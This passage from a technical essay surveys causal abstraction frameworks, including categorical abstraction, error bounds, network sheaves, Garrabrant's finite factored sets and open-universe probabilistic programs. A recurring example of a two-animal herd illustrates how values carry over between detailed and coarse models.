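- If, in addition, the rules do not allow anyone to delete a box whose output goes unused, then every detailed variable in the block of a direct cause must also have a path to the block of its effect, unless that cause is an input to the whole model.

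For the herd, α(S) is {X1, X2} and α(Y) is {Y}, so the inspectorate's model passes all three versions. Lorenz and Tull find that the example of the 99 voters is also mechanism-level, but they don't settle whether most useful abstractions are mechanism-level.

One of their examples, restated for the herd, shows what can go wrong. Suppose the weather affects the quality of the pasture, which affects the health of both animals, and the coarse model leaves out the pasture. The pasture belongs to both α(X1) and α(X2), so when we translate the two animals' coarse mechanisms separately, each translation contains its own copy of the pasture's box. Two copies of a box are equivalent to one box with a copied output only if the box is deterministic, so this abstraction passes the first version of the test and fails the second. Putting the pasture in the same block as the weather fixes the abstraction.

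The keeper with a single dose of medicine is a more worrying case. Let K, now a variable, record which animal gets the dose, and suppose that animal recovers and the other stays ill. S equals 1 either way, so a coarse model that contains K, S and Y needs no arrow from K to S. This model is a constructive abstraction, since it gives the right answer for every coarse intervention. But K has a path into the block {X1, X2}, so α(S) contains K, which is another coarse variable's block, and every version of the test fails. Here the failure is a sign of the second warden's problem, in which a choice matters to the warden but makes no difference to any coarse variable. The sign is unreliable, because the test also fails for the first warden, who loses nothing, and adding an arrow from K to S that has no effect makes the test pass.

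Englberger and Dhami independently had the idea of defining abstraction as a natural transformation, and claimed that their definition covers the usual abstractions between causal models with aligned blocks. Lorenz and Tull found a gap in the argument, which assumes that only one diagram leads from a given set of variables to another if each box appears at most once. In the inspectorate's model, two such diagrams lead from S to Y. One feeds the given value of S to the report box. The other discards the given value, draws a new S from its own box, and feeds that to the report box. If the given value is 2, the probability of a favourable report is 0.9 in the first diagram and 0.5 in the second.

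The repair is to allow only diagrams without such detours. Englberger and Dhami's definition then becomes essentially the version of mechanism-level abstraction for random mechanisms. It therefore covers fewer cases than they claimed and excludes the pasture example even when everything in it is deterministic.

Otsuka and Saigo had already used natural transformations in a 2022 paper on when causal models are equivalent. Englberger and Dhami describe that framework as starting from a map that sends the detailed graph's nodes and arrows to those of the coarse graph. This rules out some simple abstractions, such as dropping the middle variable from a chain A → B → C. It also makes merging variables difficult, because each detailed variable needs its own map to the merged one. The herd example seems to have this problem too, since X1 alone doesn't determine the total. Lorenz and Tull conclude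 that the framework suits equivalent models better than genuine abstractions.

### Running the map backwards

Englberger and Dhami also consider natural transformations from the coarse model to the detailed one. For the herd, such a map sends S = 1 to (1,0) or (0,1) with probability ½ each. Under this definition, the reversed square commutes exactly even with the partial visitor, because the average of 0.6 and 0.4 is 0.5.

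The ordinary direction merges values that have the same effects, whereas the reversed direction merges values that respond in the same way to their causes. In the reversed direction, once we know the coarse value, knowing the causes as well must not help us infer the detailed value behind it. The paper's example is a set of voters who see the same advertisements. If a group's total vote captures everything about how the advertisements affected its members, the coarse model can keep the total and drop the individual votes.

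The second warden can safely average when this condition holds. If, for a given S, nothing that affects the animals' health changes which of them is healthy, then the coarse utilities 0, 0.5 and 1 for S = 0, 1 and 2 give the correct expected utility under every intervention on those causes. The keeper's dose violates the condition, because anyone who knows K can tell exactly which animal is healthy. So the warden can average over feed and weather, if these affect both animals alike, but not over a treatment that someone can aim at one animal.

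### Why errors add up at most

Abstractions are rarely exact in practice, so it helps to know how errors accumulate when someone simplifies a model repeatedly. Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, argue that the total error should never exceed the sum of the errors of the steps. Otherwise, we could check each new model against the previous one and still know little about how far the last is from the first.

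Their maps between models have three parts. The first assigns every detailed variable to a coarse variable, and the second computes coarse values from detailed ones, as X1 + X2 does. The third, the intervention kernel, gives a probability distribution over the ways of carrying out each coarse intervention. For the herd, it gives the probability that "set S to 1" is carried out by making the first animal the healthy one. To find the error for a coarse intervention, we draw a detailed intervention from the kernel, run the detailed model, compute the coarse values, and compare their distribution with the coarse model's prediction. The map's error is the largest such discrepancy across coarse interventions.

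Rischel and Weichwald measure discrepancies by the Jensen–Shannon distance. If a fair coin decides which of two distributions to sample from, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is the amount of information the sample gives about the coin toss, and the distance is its square root. With the partial visitor, if "set S to 1" always means that the first animal is the healthy one, the two models assign probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 to a favourable report, and the distance is about 0.07 (using natural logarithms). If each animal is the healthy one half the time, the distance is zero.

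The bound follows from two properties of this distance. It satisfies the triangle inequality, so going from one distribution to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. Also, processing a sample further cannot make it easier to guess which distribution it came from. Suppose two squares are stacked, with the detailed model at the bottom, an intermediate one in the middle and the coarsest at the top. Replacing the top model's prediction with the middle model's changes the result by at most the error of the upper square. Replacing the middle model's prediction with the bottom model's changes it by at most the error of the lower square, because the translation steps before and after it cannot magnify a difference. By the triangle inequality, the total error is at most the sum of the two squares' errors.

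Any distance with these properties would work, including the largest difference in the probability of any event, which is simpler to work with. Suppose that "set S to 1" always means that the first animal is the healthy one, and that a head office copies the inspectorate's model but changes 0.5 to 0.4. The detailed model gives 0.6, the inspectorate's model 0.5 and the head office's model 0.4, so each step has an error of 0.1 and the total error is their sum, 0.2. If the second animal were always the healthy one, the detailed model would also give 0.4, and the two errors would cancel.

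Some common measures lack these properties. A standard one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one distribution predicts samples from another. Rischel and Weichwald test it on a room with two air conditioners, each with settings from 1 to 100, and a temperature scale that also runs from 1 to 100. The probability of temperature n is proportional to 1/n² if both machines are at setting 100, to 1/n³ if only the first is, and to 1/100ⁿ if the first is not. One simplification removes the second machine's influence on the temperature, and the next removes the first machine's. For the intervention that sets both machines to 100, the errors are:

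| Measure | First step | Second step | Sum | Actual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 1.52 |
| Jensen–Shannon distance | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

By the first measure, two modest simplifications together produce a large error. The original model predicts a temperature above 1 in 39% of cases, but the final model does so in only about 1%. (The paper prints 0.01%, but its formulas give roughly 1%.) Rischel and Weichwald also construct cases where the divergence at each step is arbitrarily small but the total is arbitrarily large.

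They also extend the bound, more informally, to models' errors about the world. They use a game in which one player either performs an intervention in reality or simulates it with the model, and the other sees the result and estimates the probability that it was real. The second player's best expected score measures how far the model is from reality. If a detailed model is hard to distinguish from reality in this game and the map to a coarser model has a small error, then the coarser model must be nearly as hard to distinguish, and this can be concluded without repeating the experiments.

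The bound limits the error in expected utility only when utility is a function of the coarse state. If two models never differ by more than 0.1 in the probability of any event, and a utility function over coarse states ranges from 0 to 2, the expected utilities differ by at most 0.2. This covers the first warden but not the second, whose utility depends on more than the coarse state. With the original, impartial visitor, the inspectorate's model has zero error but still gets the keeper's dose wrong.

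One could instead use a distance that gives more weight to the differences people care about. Rischel and Weichwald object that this requires deciding how important the coarse variables are before knowing whether they are the right ones. They add that anyone who knows what a model is for can skip the comparison and judge the model by the actions it recommends. This is reasonable for modelling air conditioners, but in value translation we are still looking for the utility function we would need to judge the consequences of those actions.

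### Several agents at once

The cases so far involve two models, one an abstraction of the other. *Networks of Causal Abstractions* (D'Acunto, Di Lorenzo and Barbarossa, 2025) considers a group of agents who model the same system at different levels of detail, with no shared true model. It uses network sheaves, which attach a space of possible data to every node and edge of a network, and maps from each node's space to the spaces of its edges. Here each node is an agent, the data are probability distributions, and an edge joins two agents if one's model is an abstraction of the other's. A global section assigns each agent a distribution so that, for every edge, the maps send the two agents' distributions to the same distribution on that edge.

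They do not assume that anyone knows the agents' causal graphs or equations, has run interventions, or has measured all the agents' variables together, but they require the abstractions to be linear. Each detailed variable belongs to one coarse variable's block, and each coarse variable is a weighted sum of its block. Going from the coarse model to the detailed one and back must also recover the coarse model exactly. Under these conditions, they prove when global sections exist and when agents who repeatedly exchange information with their neighbours will converge on one.

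The linear setting also offers a rare way to show that no abstraction exists. Suppose one agent has two health scores with a joint normal distribution, and weighted sums of the scores whose squared weights add up to 1 have variances ranging from 1 to 3. Another agent's single, normally distributed score can be an abstraction of this pair only if its variance is also between 1 and 3. A variance of 5 therefore rules out an abstraction without a search for a map. A variance of 2 doesn't prove that the score is an abstraction, since many unrelated quantities have that variance.

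D'Acunto and colleagues report that, on synthetic data, their learning method is competitive with earlier ones and recovers the true abstractions well. They also built a five-agent trading system from real returns on industry portfolios at two levels of aggregation. They defined the true network themselves, and their method recovered it with high precision from the agents' distributions. They then checked how using the learned maps instead of the true ones affected portfolio choice. Finally, they worked out what the coarsest agent would have to believe for the portfolios chosen by a group of investors to be optimal.

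This is encouraging evidence that the method can recover abstractions known to exist and to be linear, but it doesn't show whether independently developed models would be related in this way. The final exercise is close to the reverse of value translation, since it assumes how the investors trade risk against return and infers their beliefs from their choices. Agreement along an edge is only agreement about probabilities, so it cannot rule out a map that swaps the two animals.

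### Can a utility function be a query?

In Lorenz and Tull's framework, any process with stated inputs and outputs can be a query, so a utility function can be one. In the category of finite sets, a utility function is a deterministic channel from states to a small set of numbers, such as {0, 1, 2}. An expected utility is not a channel between finite sets, so it has to be computed separately at the end. Lorenz and Tull mention a larger category that includes real numbers and expected values, but they leave its use for abstraction to future work.

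If u is a detailed utility function and v a coarse one, the square for this query commutes when v(τ(x)) = u(x) for every detailed state x. This is the earlier condition for an exact coarse version, which the first warden's utility meets and the second's does not. For the second warden, we could let v(1) be a lottery that gives utility 1 or 0 with equal probability, but the square still wouldn't commute, because the detailed model gives a definite utility in each state. With a lottery, the square can commute only if we use the reversed map, which requires the condition for safe averaging.

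Stating the condition as a square is useful because commuting squares can be combined. If the utility square commutes, it still commutes after any matched intervention, so one check covers every plan that both models can describe. The condition also holds across a chain of models if each link has its own commuting utility square.

Neither kind of abstraction requires a detailed query to have a coarse counterpart. A downward abstraction finds a detailed version of each query in the coarse model, and an upward abstraction may leave detailed queries out. The inspectorate's model therefore still counts as a perfect abstraction even if the second warden's utility is a query only in the detailed model. We can add a rule that certain detailed queries must have coarse counterparts, but somebody has to express the value first, just as they do when writing the utility into the model as a variable.

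These frameworks also start from variables someone has already chosen. Lorenz and Tull begin with a list of wires and boxes, Rischel and Weichwald and Englberger and Dhami with the nodes of a graph, and D'Acunto and colleagues with a fixed number of measurements for each agent. Lorenz and Tull sketch a more general version that needs no such list in an appendix, but do not develop it. So a newborn calf still has no wire, and the third warden still has to list the steps of a treatment in advance. Another branch of category theory, however, compares systems by how they behave over time.

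Category theory offers a small improvement for people who value things at several levels. It lets a total be a query instead of a variable, so nobody can set it to a value that contradicts its parts. In practice, this is a tidier version of writing X1 + X2 wherever the total matters, and it works only where such a formula exists.

Category theory also leaves open the choice between variables. A reversible channel turns (X1, X2) into (X1, D), where D records whether the animals are in the same condition. The two descriptions are therefore isomorphic (interchangeable, in category theory) until someone specifies which interventions are possible.

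## Can a model do without a fixed list of variables?

Every framework so far starts from variables that someone has already chosen. Scott Garrabrant, who studied the foundations of AI alignment at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that this choice affects causal inference more than people notice. When researchers use causal graphs to infer cause and effect from statistics, they also rely on an earlier decision about how to divide the world into variables. Garrabrant's *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021) starts instead from a set of possible worlds and counts every way of sorting them as a variable. *Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) restates the theory in the usual language of probability and compares it with causal graphs.

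In an interview with Daniel Filan, *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, Garrabrant calls the underlying view "variable non-realism". On this view, a variable is nothing more than the information it carries. If X and X′ always have the same value, an arrow into Y still has to start at one of them, and Garrabrant thinks it makes no sense to ask which.

### Sixteen possible worlds

A factored set is a set of possible worlds written as a product of independent factors. For example, the points on a map can be factored into longitude and latitude. Any longitude can go with any latitude, and each pair picks out exactly one point.

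For the herd, the factors are X1, X2 and a noise factor N. The noise behind the visitor's report was a number between 0 and 1, but the 2021 theory requires a finite number of worlds, so N is now the number of healthy animals the visitor must see before filing a favourable report. N equals 0, 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, and Y = 1 whenever S ≥ N. A favourable report then has the same probabilities as before. There are 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 possible worlds.

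Any function on these worlds is a variable. One variable is derived from another if the value of the second always determines the value of the first. For example, S is derived from the pair (X1, X2), and Y from the pair (S, N). A causal graph with S as an extra node allowed impossible interventions, such as setting S to 2 while both animals are ill. None of the sixteen worlds has that combination, so no change from one world to another can produce it.

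Factors are different from the nodes of a graph. N, the extra randomness that goes into the report once we know the animals' health, is a factor. The report itself is not, because it depends on the animals. A probability distribution factorizes if all the factors are independent under it, so that P(x1, x2, n) = P(x1) P(x2) P(n).

### Which factors does a variable depend on?

The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that fixes its value. Two variables are structurally independent if their histories have no factor in common. X1 and X2 are structurally independent, but S and Y are not, because both depend on the two animals.

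Conditioning makes the definition harder. Suppose we learn that S = 1. X1 is still enough to fix X1, and X2 to fix X2, so on the simple definition they would remain independent. But each now determines the other. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore add a condition. Let C be the set of worlds that remain possible and J a set of factors. J generates a variable given C if

- within C, the factors in J fix the variable's value, and
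- C = C_J × C_rest, which means that every combination of J's values found in C occurs there with every combination of the other factors' values found in C.

The history given C is the smallest J that meets both conditions. A smallest J always exists because if two sets of factors generate a variable, the factors they share also generate it. When S = 1, {X1} fails the second condition because X1 = 1 occurs with X2 = 0 but never with X2 = 1. {X1, X2} passes because the two remaining states of the herd each occur with all four values of N.

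| Variable | History | History given S = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X1 | {X1} | {X1, X2} |
| S | {X1, X2} | empty |
| D (are the animals in the same condition?) | {X1, X2} | empty |
| Y | {X1, X2, N} | {N} |

Two variables are structurally independent given a third if their histories are disjoint for every value of the third. The report is structurally independent of the pair (X1, X2) given S. If S = 1, the report's history is {N} and the pair's is {X1, X2}. If S is 0 or 2, the animals' health is fixed, so the pair's history is empty.

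Histories also define an order in time. One variable is structurally before another if its history is contained in the other's, and strictly before if the other's history also includes additional factors. X1 is strictly before S, which is strictly before Y. The idea is that if the factors' values became known one by one, the earlier variable would never be settled after the later one. A coarse description therefore never comes later than a detailed description of the same thing.

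This ordering first interested Garrabrant because it might resolve some loops in decision-making. A chess player's prediction of how the game will go influences the next move, which influences how the game goes. If the prediction is a coarse version of the outcome, the prediction can come before the move and the full outcome after it. The loop appears only if we treat the prediction and the outcome as one variable.

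### Why no causal graph can hold a total and its parts

A total and its parts cannot share a faithful causal graph. The proof for the herd uses d-separation, the standard rule for reading independences off a graph. *A Theory of Structural Independence* (Mayer, 2025) states this rule compactly. A walk is a sequence of nodes in which an arrow in either direction joins each node to the next. A collider is a node on the walk where the arrows on both sides point into it. Two groups of nodes are connected given a set Z if some walk between them has colliders at exactly the intermediate nodes in Z. Otherwise, Z d-separates them.

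Three facts hold for the herd:

- Y is independent of (X1, X2) given S.
- Y is independent of S given (X1, X2), because the animals' health already fixes S.
- Y is not independent of S.

Suppose some graph had d-separations that matched these facts exactly. By the third fact, a walk without colliders must lead from Y to S. Starting from Y, this walk first reaches either S or one of the animals. If it reaches S first, the part up to S avoids both animals and has no colliders, so it connects Y to S given (X1, X2), which contradicts the second fact. If it reaches an animal first, the part up to that animal avoids S and has no colliders, so it connects Y to that animal given S, which contradicts the first fact. So no such graph exists, even with hidden variables, because the walk can pass through them.

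The general rule here is the intersection axiom: if A is independent of B given C, and of C given B, then A is independent of B and C together. Every causal graph satisfies it. Ordinary probability is guaranteed to satisfy it only when every combination of values is possible, and some combinations of a total and its parts are always impossible. Structural independence need not satisfy it. In the sixteen-world model, the first two facts are structural independences and the histories of Y and S overlap, so the model represents all three facts correctly.

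An older rule, D-separation (with a capital D), allows nodes that are exact functions of their causes. But as Mayer notes, it doesn't specify those functions, whereas a factored set does. In the example, the report depends on the animals only through their total because of the particular functions involved.

### Independence under every distribution

The central theorem is that, for any three variables X, Y and Z on a finite factored set, X and Y are structurally independent given Z if and only if they are independent given Z under every distribution that factorizes.

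Garrabrant's original proof turns events into polynomials. Write a0 and a1 for the probabilities that the first animal is ill or healthy, b0 and b1 for the second animal, and n0 to n3 for the four values of N. Then "S = 1" corresponds to

(a1b0 + a0b1)(n0 + n1 + n2 + n3).

The first bracket cannot be split into a part about one animal and a part about the other, which is why the two animals enter histories together once we know that S = 1. To check that Y is independent of X1 in this case, we need two products to be equal. One multiplies the polynomial for "S = 1" by the polynomial for "S = 1, X1 = 1 and Y = 1", which is a1b0(n0 + n1). The other multiplies the polynomial for "S = 1 and X1 = 1" by the one for "S = 1 and Y = 1":

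a1b0(n0 + n1 + n2 + n3) × (a1b0 + a0b1)(n0 + n1).

Both products multiply the same four expressions, a1b0 and the three brackets, so they are equal for any probabilities. The other direction of the theorem, which is harder to prove, is that if two variables' histories share a factor, some factorizing distribution makes the variables dependent.

Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a stronger version. If an independence survives every sufficiently small change to the factors' probabilities, it must be structural, because a polynomial that is zero throughout a small region is zero everywhere. Any other independence is a coincidence of the numbers. For example, X1 is independent of D in the original herd only because the second animal is healthy with probability exactly one half. At 0.51, the chance that the animals match is 0.51 if the first is healthy and 0.49 if it is ill. (The paper makes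 the same point with two coins but biases the wrong one, which leaves the independence intact.)

The classical theorem about d-separation is a special case. To turn a graph into a factored set, we create one factor for each node and each combination of its causes' values. The herd's graph, with arrows from X1 and X2 to Y, gives one factor for each animal and four for the visitor, one for the visitor's response to each state of the herd. These six two-valued factors give 64 worlds. Two groups of nodes are d-separated in the graph exactly when they are structurally independent in this factored set, and one node is an ancestor of another exactly when it is strictly earlier.

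The 64-world model cannot express everything the 16-world model can. The visitor's responses to (1,0) and (0,1) are separate factors, so the report still depends on which animal is healthy when S = 1. The model should allow this dependence, because the graph also fits the partial visitor, who prefers the first animal. To state that the visitor only counts, we have to choose different factors, and the graph gives no basis for that choice.

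### Which concepts are primitive?

If someone has to choose the factors, we may have only replaced one arbitrary choice with another. Garrabrant answers that we can sometimes infer the factors. The example adapts a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Suppose a symbol is either 0 or 1 and either blue or green. It is "bleen" if it is a blue 0 or a green 1, and "grue" if it is a green 0 or a blue 1. These seem like worse concepts than colour and number, but it is hard to say why. Someone who grew up with them could define "blue" as "a bleen 0 or a grue 1", which is no more complicated than our definition of "bleen".

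Independence can break the tie. Suppose the symbol is blue with probability 0.7 and, independently, 0 with probability 0.8. A 0 is bleen with probability 0.7 and a 1 with probability 0.3, so bleenness depends on number. It also depends on colour. We can now work out the order:

1. Colour and number are independent. If this is not a coincidence, their histories are disjoint.
2. Number and bleenness together fix colour, so every factor in colour's history belongs to number's history or to bleenness's.
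3. By step 1, none of them belongs to number's history, so they all belong to bleenness's.
4. The same argument puts number's whole history inside bleenness's.

Colour and number both vary, so neither history is empty, and each must be strictly smaller than the history of bleenness. Both are therefore strictly earlier than bleenness, which is derived from them. This holds in every factored set that fits the data, including those with hidden factors. Mayer gives a similar result for numerical variables in a structural causal model. If V1 is independent of V1 + V2, and this is not a coincidence, then V1 is an ancestor of V2.

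The same reasoning applies to the choice between X2 and D. If each animal is healthy with probability 0.6 instead of 0.5, X1 and X2 are independent but D depends on both, so D is the derived concept. This gives a reason to prefer X2 without knowing what vets can do. It also makes part of the choice of variables depend on evidence, which no earlier framework did. But whether a concept is primitive doesn't determine whether it is worth caring about, since the first warden's total is also derived.

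With the original probabilities, the method fails. X1, X2 and D are then pairwise independent, but any two of them determine the third. If all three independences were structural, X1's history would lie within the combined histories of X2 and D and also be disjoint from both. It would then be empty, so X1 could never vary. No factored set therefore satisfies all these conditions, and the data give no reason to drop one independence rather than another.

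This is the uniform distribution on four states, one of the simplest distributions, and it is a serious problem for the theory. Garrabrant told Filan that in both factored sets and causal graphs, the independences that result from probabilities such as one half count as freak coincidences. Yet a reasoner with no information about a question will often assign such probabilities. Garrabrant has suggested adding symmetries, such as swapping two factors, to the factored set, but called this only a fragment of a solution.

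*Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption* (2026) raises a wider doubt about whether exact independence remains plausible as systems become more complex, since structural principles only sometimes explain it. The paper also discusses variables that others almost determine, which are probably more common in practice than variables that are exact totals of others. Factored sets handle exact dependence well but can't represent approximate dependence. A factor that changes a variable in one world out of a million belongs to that variable's history as fully as any other factor.

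### What would it mean to change the total?

In a factored set, we can build a new world from two existing ones by taking the values of some factors from one and the rest from the other. Garrabrant calls this operation a chimera function. It gives a clear meaning to "What if the first animal had been healthy?", because we change X1 and leave X2 and N alone. "What if the total had been 1?" is less clear, because if both animals are ill, we could cure either one to get that total.

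Garrabrant calls a variable counterfactable if its value determines every factor in its history. X1 is counterfactable, but S is not, because S = 1 does not determine which animal is healthy.

Few interesting variables pass this test, so it also has a relative version. S is counterfactable relative to another variable W if the factors in S's history, taken together, are structurally independent of W given S. Equivalently, W can be computed from S and factors outside S's history. S is therefore counterfactable relative to the report Y, which depends only on S and N, but not relative to X1, which can't be computed this way.

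W is meant to represent whatever an agent cares about. For the first warden, W is S itself, so every way of changing the total is equally good and the instruction "change the total" is well defined. For the second warden, W is X1, so the instruction is ambiguous. With the partial visitor, S would no longer be counterfactable relative to the report either, just as total cholesterol is not counterfactable relative to heart disease.

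This is close to the abstract invariance condition, which also requires merged states to have the same effects for every setting of the noise, but we can apply this test to any W. With a causal model, we had to add the second warden's utility as an extra variable with its own equation. Here it is already a variable, like every other function on the worlds, though someone still has to know which function it is. The test also only detects an ambiguity and cannot resolve it.

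The total can pass the test without being all a warden needs to know. For the keeper with one dose of medicine, we can replace the factors X1 and X2 with a single factor K, which records which animal gets the dose and recovers. S now equals 1 in every world, so its history is empty and it is trivially counterfactable relative to everything, including X1. Nobody can change the total, so there is no ambiguity about how to change it. But the second warden still cares a great deal about K, and a planner who looks only at S will ignore it.

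### A list of factors instead

Factored sets completely remove one obstruction by letting a single model include both a total and its parts, with the right independences and no impossible interventions. This works even when nobody has a neat formula for the higher-level quantity. For example, if a friend's well-being depends on the detailed state of the friend's body, then it is a function on the possible worlds and therefore a variable, however complicated that function is.

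The third warden, who objects to sedation, also benefits if each possible world is a complete course of events. "Healthy without ever having been sedated" is then a variable, just as "healthy" is, and nobody has to decide in advance which steps of a treatment to record. (A history in Garrabrant's sense does not help here, because it is a set of factors, not a course of events.) But someone still has to list every independent source of randomness, because the factors must together determine the whole course of events.

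The newborn calf example shows the same limitation. We can add a factor B for whether a calf is born and a factor X3 for its health, and define the total as X1 + X2 + B × X3. This is the earlier trick of reserving spare variables, and we still have to guess how large the herd could get. We therefore still need a fixed list, now of factors instead of variables.

### Infinitely many factors

Garrabrant's theorem fails if the list is allowed to be infinite. In an endless series of independent coin flips, with one factor for each flip, the questions "Did every coin land heads?" and "Did every coin land tails?" both depend on every flip, so they should not count as structurally independent. Yet they are independent under every distribution that factorizes. All heads can have a positive probability only if the later coins are almost certain to land heads, which gives all tails a probability of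 zero. At least one question therefore has a certain answer, which makes it independent of the other.

Some variables don't even have a history. Suppose we flip infinitely many coins and want to know whether only finitely many landed heads. We can ignore the first million flips and still find out from the rest, and no single flip is essential. The smallest sufficient set of flips would therefore have to be empty, but we can't answer the question without looking at any flips.

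Mayer fixes both problems by choosing a reference distribution and considering only distributions that agree with it about which events have probability zero. Such events then don't affect histories. At least one of the questions about all heads and all tails has a settled answer and an empty history. So does the question about finitely many heads, because the probability of finitely many heads is 0 or 1 by Kolmogorov's zero–one law. With this restriction, Mayer proves the theorem for any number of factors, including factors with a continuous range of values, so the original noise between 0 and 1 is allowed again. Mayer leaves open how to extend the theory to processes in continuous time.

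The definition of history needs the reference distribution. Mayer constructs two continuous factors and a variable Z such that, for typical values of Z, four worlds remain possible, pairing each of two values of one factor with each of two values of the other. In a finite factored set, this would make the factors independent given Z. But under the uniform distribution, one of the four worlds is slightly less likely than the others (by a sixteenth, in Mayer's example), which makes the factors dependent. Under a distribution that puts equal weight on just four such worlds, the factors are independent, so no single definition of history gives the right answer for both distributions.

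In the finite theory, a variable's history depends only on the factors, not on what anyone believes about their probabilities. But in Mayer's version, agents who disagree about which events have probability zero may assign the same variable different histories, which matters when they compare models.

### How hard is it to find the factors?

Inferring the factors was easy in the example of grue and bleen, but it may be very hard in general. Garrabrant counted the ways of writing a set of a given size as a product of factors:

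| Number of worlds | Ways to factor them |
|---|---|
| 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 61 |
| 8 | 1,681 |
| 12 | 13,638,241 |
| 16 | 181,880,899,201 |
| 17 | 1 |

The four ways of factoring the herd's four states are (X1, X2), (X1, D), (X2, D) and a trivial one with a single four-valued factor. Our model uses one of about 182 billion ways of factoring sixteen worlds. If we add one more world, in which a fire destroys the herd before the visit, only the trivial factorization is left, because 17 is prime.

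For this reason, Garrabrant leaves the observed worlds unfactored. A model in this part of the theory is a factored set with a function that sends each of its worlds to an observed one. To include the fire, we add a two-valued factor, which gives 32 worlds, and send all 16 worlds with a fire to the same observation. Hidden factors also allow for noise. In one of Garrabrant's examples, the observed worlds are strings of three bits, where the third bit is a noisy copy of the second. The model has twelve worlds for the eight strings because its third factor has three values, which make the third bit 0, make it 1 or make it copy the second. Garrabrant proves that the first bit comes before the second, and the second before the third, in every model that satisfies a short list of independences and dependences among the bits.

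Since a model can be larger than the set of observations, a search through models has no obvious stopping point. Garrabrant did not know whether a computer could always decide, from a list of independences and dependences, if one variable must come before another. Checking larger and larger models can show that an order does not follow, but to show that it does, we need either a proof or a limit on the size of the models we have to check. Searching for proofs like the one for three bits is possible in principle, but it is unclear whether anyone can make it efficient.

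### From one agent's factors to another's

Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that researchers have kept separate causal models for different levels, with maps between them, because one graph cannot hold variables that determine each other. They propose putting every level into one factored set instead. This suits a single agent who thinks at several levels, but translating values involves two agents with two models. Neither Garrabrant's papers nor Mayer's define a map from one agent's factored set to another's. Their maps go from a factored set to observations.

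Such a map would not be hard to define. The inspectorate's factored set has two factors, S and N, and twelve worlds. The abstraction map τ sends (x1, x2, n) to (x1 + x2, n). A natural requirement is that the coarse factors have disjoint histories when computed from the detailed worlds. They do, because the history of S is {X1, X2} and the history of N is {N}. Every factorizing distribution on the detailed worlds then gives a factorizing distribution on the coarse ones. By the central theorem, every structural independence in the coarse model is therefore also structural in the detailed one.

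But this is constructive abstraction with factors in place of variables, and it has the same problems. The map merges (1,0) with (0,1), so it still loses what the second warden values. If both models are equally detailed, a map that swaps the two animals preserves every history.

If two agents have factored sets that model the same observations, any utility function over those observations carries over directly, but a utility function over hidden variables does not. The theory doesn't guarantee that the other agent has similar hidden variables, or any at all, because every distribution over observations has a trivial model whose only factor is the observation itself. If the visitor's report is all that two agents share, for example, one of them can model it perfectly as a single coin flip, without representing any animals.

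## Can programs represent a world whose objects are not listed in advance?

Factored sets still need a fixed list of factors, so they are a poor fit for a radar operator's problem. Aircraft appear on the screen as identical blips, the radar misses some aircraft, some blips are false alarms, and the operator does not know how many aircraft there are. *BLOG* (Milch, Marthi and colleagues, 2005) introduced a language for such problems. Its models are "open-universe", meaning that they assign probabilities to possible worlds with different numbers of objects, with no upper limit on that number.

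Suppose that one, two or three aircraft are equally likely, that the radar detects each with probability 0.8, and that there are no false alarms. If two blips appear, there must be at least two aircraft. Two aircraft produce two blips with probability 0.8² = 0.64, and three do so with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. The probability that there is a third, undetected aircraft is therefore 0.384/(0.64 + 0.384) = 0.375.

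An ordinary causal graph with probabilities can generate a world by setting one variable at a time. Russell (2015), in *Unifying Logic and Probability*, explains that an open-universe model also has steps that add objects. In one example, the model generates one to three regions, then zero to four houses for each region. It then samples whether each region has an earthquake and whether each house has a burglary and a ringing alarm. A region with h houses can be in 2 × 4ʰ conditions, for a total of 682 across the allowed values of h. With one to three regions, a few lines of code cover 682 + 682² + 682³ = 317,680,374 worlds.

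Each object also has a record of its origin, such as "the third house in the second region". Because of these records, only one sequence of random choices leads to each world, and the world's probability is the product of the probabilities of those choices.

These models also work on real data. NET-VISA, an open-universe model built to help monitor the nuclear test ban, infers earthquakes and explosions from seismic signals, most of which are false alarms. In 2009, the United Nations' automated bulletin missed 27.4% of events with magnitudes between 3 and 4, while NET-VISA missed 11.1%.

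### Intervening on a program

Intervening on a program is more complicated than replacing an equation, because a program computes its variables in some order. *From Programs to Causal Models* (Icard, 2017) defines an intervention as a change to the code. The altered program sets the chosen variables to their values at the start. Before each later instruction, it checks whether that instruction would overwrite one of them. If so, it leaves the value unchanged and otherwise proceeds as usual.

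Icard gives an example in which this has a surprising result. Bea and Cam would each help their neighbour Alf in an emergency, but not if the other is already helping. The program first checks whether Cam is helping and, if not, records that Bea intends to help. It then does the same with their roles swapped, and finally both act on their intentions. If Alf is in trouble, neither sees the other helping, so both go. But if we also hold "Bea is helping" at true from the start, Cam sees Bea there and stays at home.

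We set a variable to the value it would have had anyway, and another variable changed. This cannot happen in a structural causal model, which obeys a rule called composition: if setting A would lead to both B and C, then setting A and B together would also lead to C.

### When do programs and equations agree?

Ibeling and Icard (2019), in *On Open-Universe Causal Reasoning*, identify a class of programs that do behave like causal models. They first extend structural equations to infinitely many variables. One variable might be the position of the 77th aircraft, with the special value "undefined" if there are fewer than 77. Every variable has a whole-number time, and its equation may use any number of earlier variables, even infinitely many. A single computer procedure must be able to evaluate every equation. Since the times have a starting point, we can solve the equations in order, and they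 have exactly one solution.

The programs are Turing machines, the standard idealised computers that read and write symbols on a tape. Each has a work tape for its calculations and a separate variable tape, which is write-only, so it can never change a value once it has written it. Ibeling and Icard consider programs that meet three conditions:

- The program gives every variable a value under every intervention that a computer could carry out.
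- It is functional, meaning that holding variables at the values they would have had anyway changes nothing. Bea and Cam's program fails this condition.
- It is monotone, meaning that some computable assignment of times lets variables influence only later ones.

They prove that every system of equations of this kind has an equivalent program that meets the conditions, and vice versa. Two models are equivalent if they give every variable the same value under every computable intervention. To turn equations into a program, we compute the variables one by one, starting with any earlier variables that an equation needs. To turn a program into equations, we find each variable X for any given values of the others by holding the others at those values and running the program until it writes X. The theorem treats all coin flips as already settled, but a tape of random bits can supply them.

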